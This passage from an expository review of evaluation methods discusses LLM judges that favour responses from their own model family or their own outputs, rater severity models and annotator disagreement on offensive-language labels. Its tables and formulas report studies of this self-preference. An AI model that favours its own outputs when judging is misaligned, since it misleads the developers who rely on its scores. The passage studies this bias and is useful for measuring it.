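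Awuni and colleagues test whether a judge favors its own family by comparing the support that family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges. The family's strength is the same in both, so it cancels out. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix any favoritism with real differences in strength.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for others |
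|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own model families equally. The obvious test makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

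The judges may have been responding to familiarity. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to them per token, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a cause. Controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce the favouritism, but the two human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

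Including a judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Some of those changes may come from unstable judging, because swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict in 55% of cases.

Human grades can also serve as the reference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, modelled a judge's score as

score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

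where the two bias terms apply only to the judge's own responses and to those of its relatives. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a self-bias of 0.25 and no leniency, a judge gives its own response of quality 0.5 a score of 0.65 and an equally good rival 0.40. Among nine models, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

This method relies on accurate human scores. Errors in them make the judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is, so if the judge's own responses really are better, part of that advantage will look like self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues averaged the scores of three trained annotators for each response, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

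Self-preference may also depend on what the judge can recognise. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which were selected from a common pool and so carried no writing style. In blind judging, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and severity. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Evaluators can easily hide such labels, but the judge can still recognise a familiar style.

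### Panels that mix people and language models

Setting the average severity of all raters to zero, as is usual, can mislead when a panel mixes people and language models. In the Mandarin study, examiner 1 had an overall severity of −0.20, slightly more lenient than average. If the two examiners were the whole panel, the same examiner would have a severity of about 0.31 and count as harsh. With ten models and two people, the "average rater" is mostly a language model, and a fair average is the score such a rater would give. An evaluator who wants a human standard can set the average severity of the people to zero and measure the models relative to that.

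Rasch models treat raters' errors as independent, but language models used as raters may share preferences, which would make their errors correlated. If the errors of ten language models correlate at 0.5, averaging their ratings reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent raters would. A Rasch model that ignores this correlation will greatly understate the uncertainty, and adding more language models as raters will hardly reduce the error.

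A sensible design has language models grade every response and people grade a random subset from every system. The analyst can then use the responses graded by both to estimate each language model's severity for each system and criterion. But if a model's severity can vary by system, the comparison between systems depends on the human grades, and the models' grades mainly help show whether the responses people graded were typical. Reducing human grading further requires assuming that these variations in severity are small, which the analyst can test using the responses graded by both.

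### Harshness as a legitimate standard

Critics object that subtracting severity, as the methods so far do, can discard information because a harsh rater may be right. An expert may see faults that others miss, and members of a group that a comment insults may reasonably set a lower bar for calling it offensive.

Suppose four crowdworkers and a doctor grade medical answers, half of which contain a dangerous error that only the doctor notices. The crowdworkers give everything a 4, while the doctor gives the sound answers a 4 and the faulty ones a 2. If the doctor grades both kinds, an additive correction raises all the doctor's grades by one point. The faulty answers still score lower, but only by 0.4 points when averaged over the five raters. If the doctor grades only faulty answers, the correction raises every 2 to a 4, so the faulty answers score the same as the sound ones. Adding a consistency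 parameter could make matters worse, because the model may give less weight to a rater who disagrees with the majority.

There is some evidence that disagreement is systematic. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of text labelled for hateful, toxic or offensive language. Their models give each annotator a personal baseline, similar to a severity. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator trait, such as age or gender, had a clear effect on its own. But traits did change how people reacted to particular texts. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

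A single severity for "older raters" would therefore miss most of what distinguishes them. But the patterns varied between datasets, and when Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Some apparent group differences may therefore not be real, even though disagreement can carry information.

Defenders of adjustment can reply that evaluators can estimate severity without discarding it. An evaluation can report a system's quality together with the grades that different standards would produce, such as the 4.22 and 4.67 that the harsh and lenient raters in the earlier Rasch example would give a response of quality 2. If the harsher rater represents the experts, a developer can rank systems by quality and still use the experts' thresholds to decide whether an answer is acceptable. It would also help to ask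 experts to name the faults they see, because if other raters lower their grades once someone points out the error, the experts had noticed a real fault.

### Different cutpoints or different scales

This reply works only if raters would put the responses in the same order. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, studied a case where they didn't. Ten annotators each decided whether 3,000 Italian comments about immigration were racist. One said yes to 379 comments and another to 1,575. A Dirichlet process grouped the annotators by how they ordered the comments, and each group had its own scale:

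P(annotator j says yes) = Φ(λ_j × position on the group's scale − γ_j)

Here γ_j is the annotator's threshold, and λ_j measures how sharply the annotator distinguishes comments. Fitting the model produced two groups, of six and four people, whose scales correlated at 0.60. If positions on both scales are normally distributed, the two groups would order about 70% of pairs of comments the same way.

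The next table applies the estimated parameters of three annotators to invented comments. Annotators 1 and 9 belong to the first group and annotator 10 to the second.

| Comment's position on the two scales | Annotator 1 (threshold 2.03) | Annotator 9 (threshold −0.09) | Annotator 10 (threshold −0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 57% | over 99% | 28% |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | under 1% | 23% | 99% |

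Annotators 1 and 9 disagree about how racist a comment has to be before they say yes, but they put the three comments in the same order. Their disagreement comes from different cutpoints, so a severity correction can reconcile them. Annotators 9 and 10 have almost the same threshold and look equally severe on the first comment, but they reverse the order of the other two, so no change of cutpoints could make them agree.

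The groups disagreed most about comments with political language, which supports the idea that they drew the line between opinion and racism differently. But the ten annotators had similar backgrounds, so the study can't link the two views to social groups. Cucco and colleagues also compare correlated scales only with uncorrelated ones and don't test two scales directly against one. Because the labels were yes or no, each annotator had one threshold. The same approach extends to graded scales, where it would also have to separate differences in how annotators order items from centrality.

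When groups of raters use different scales, the average quality may not match anyone's view. The evaluator can report each system's quality separately for each group and, if the rankings differ, say which group's judgment the decision follows. This requires every group to have graded responses from every system. Cucco and colleagues had ten labels for each comment, but two grades per response will rarely be enough to distinguish a second scale from noise.
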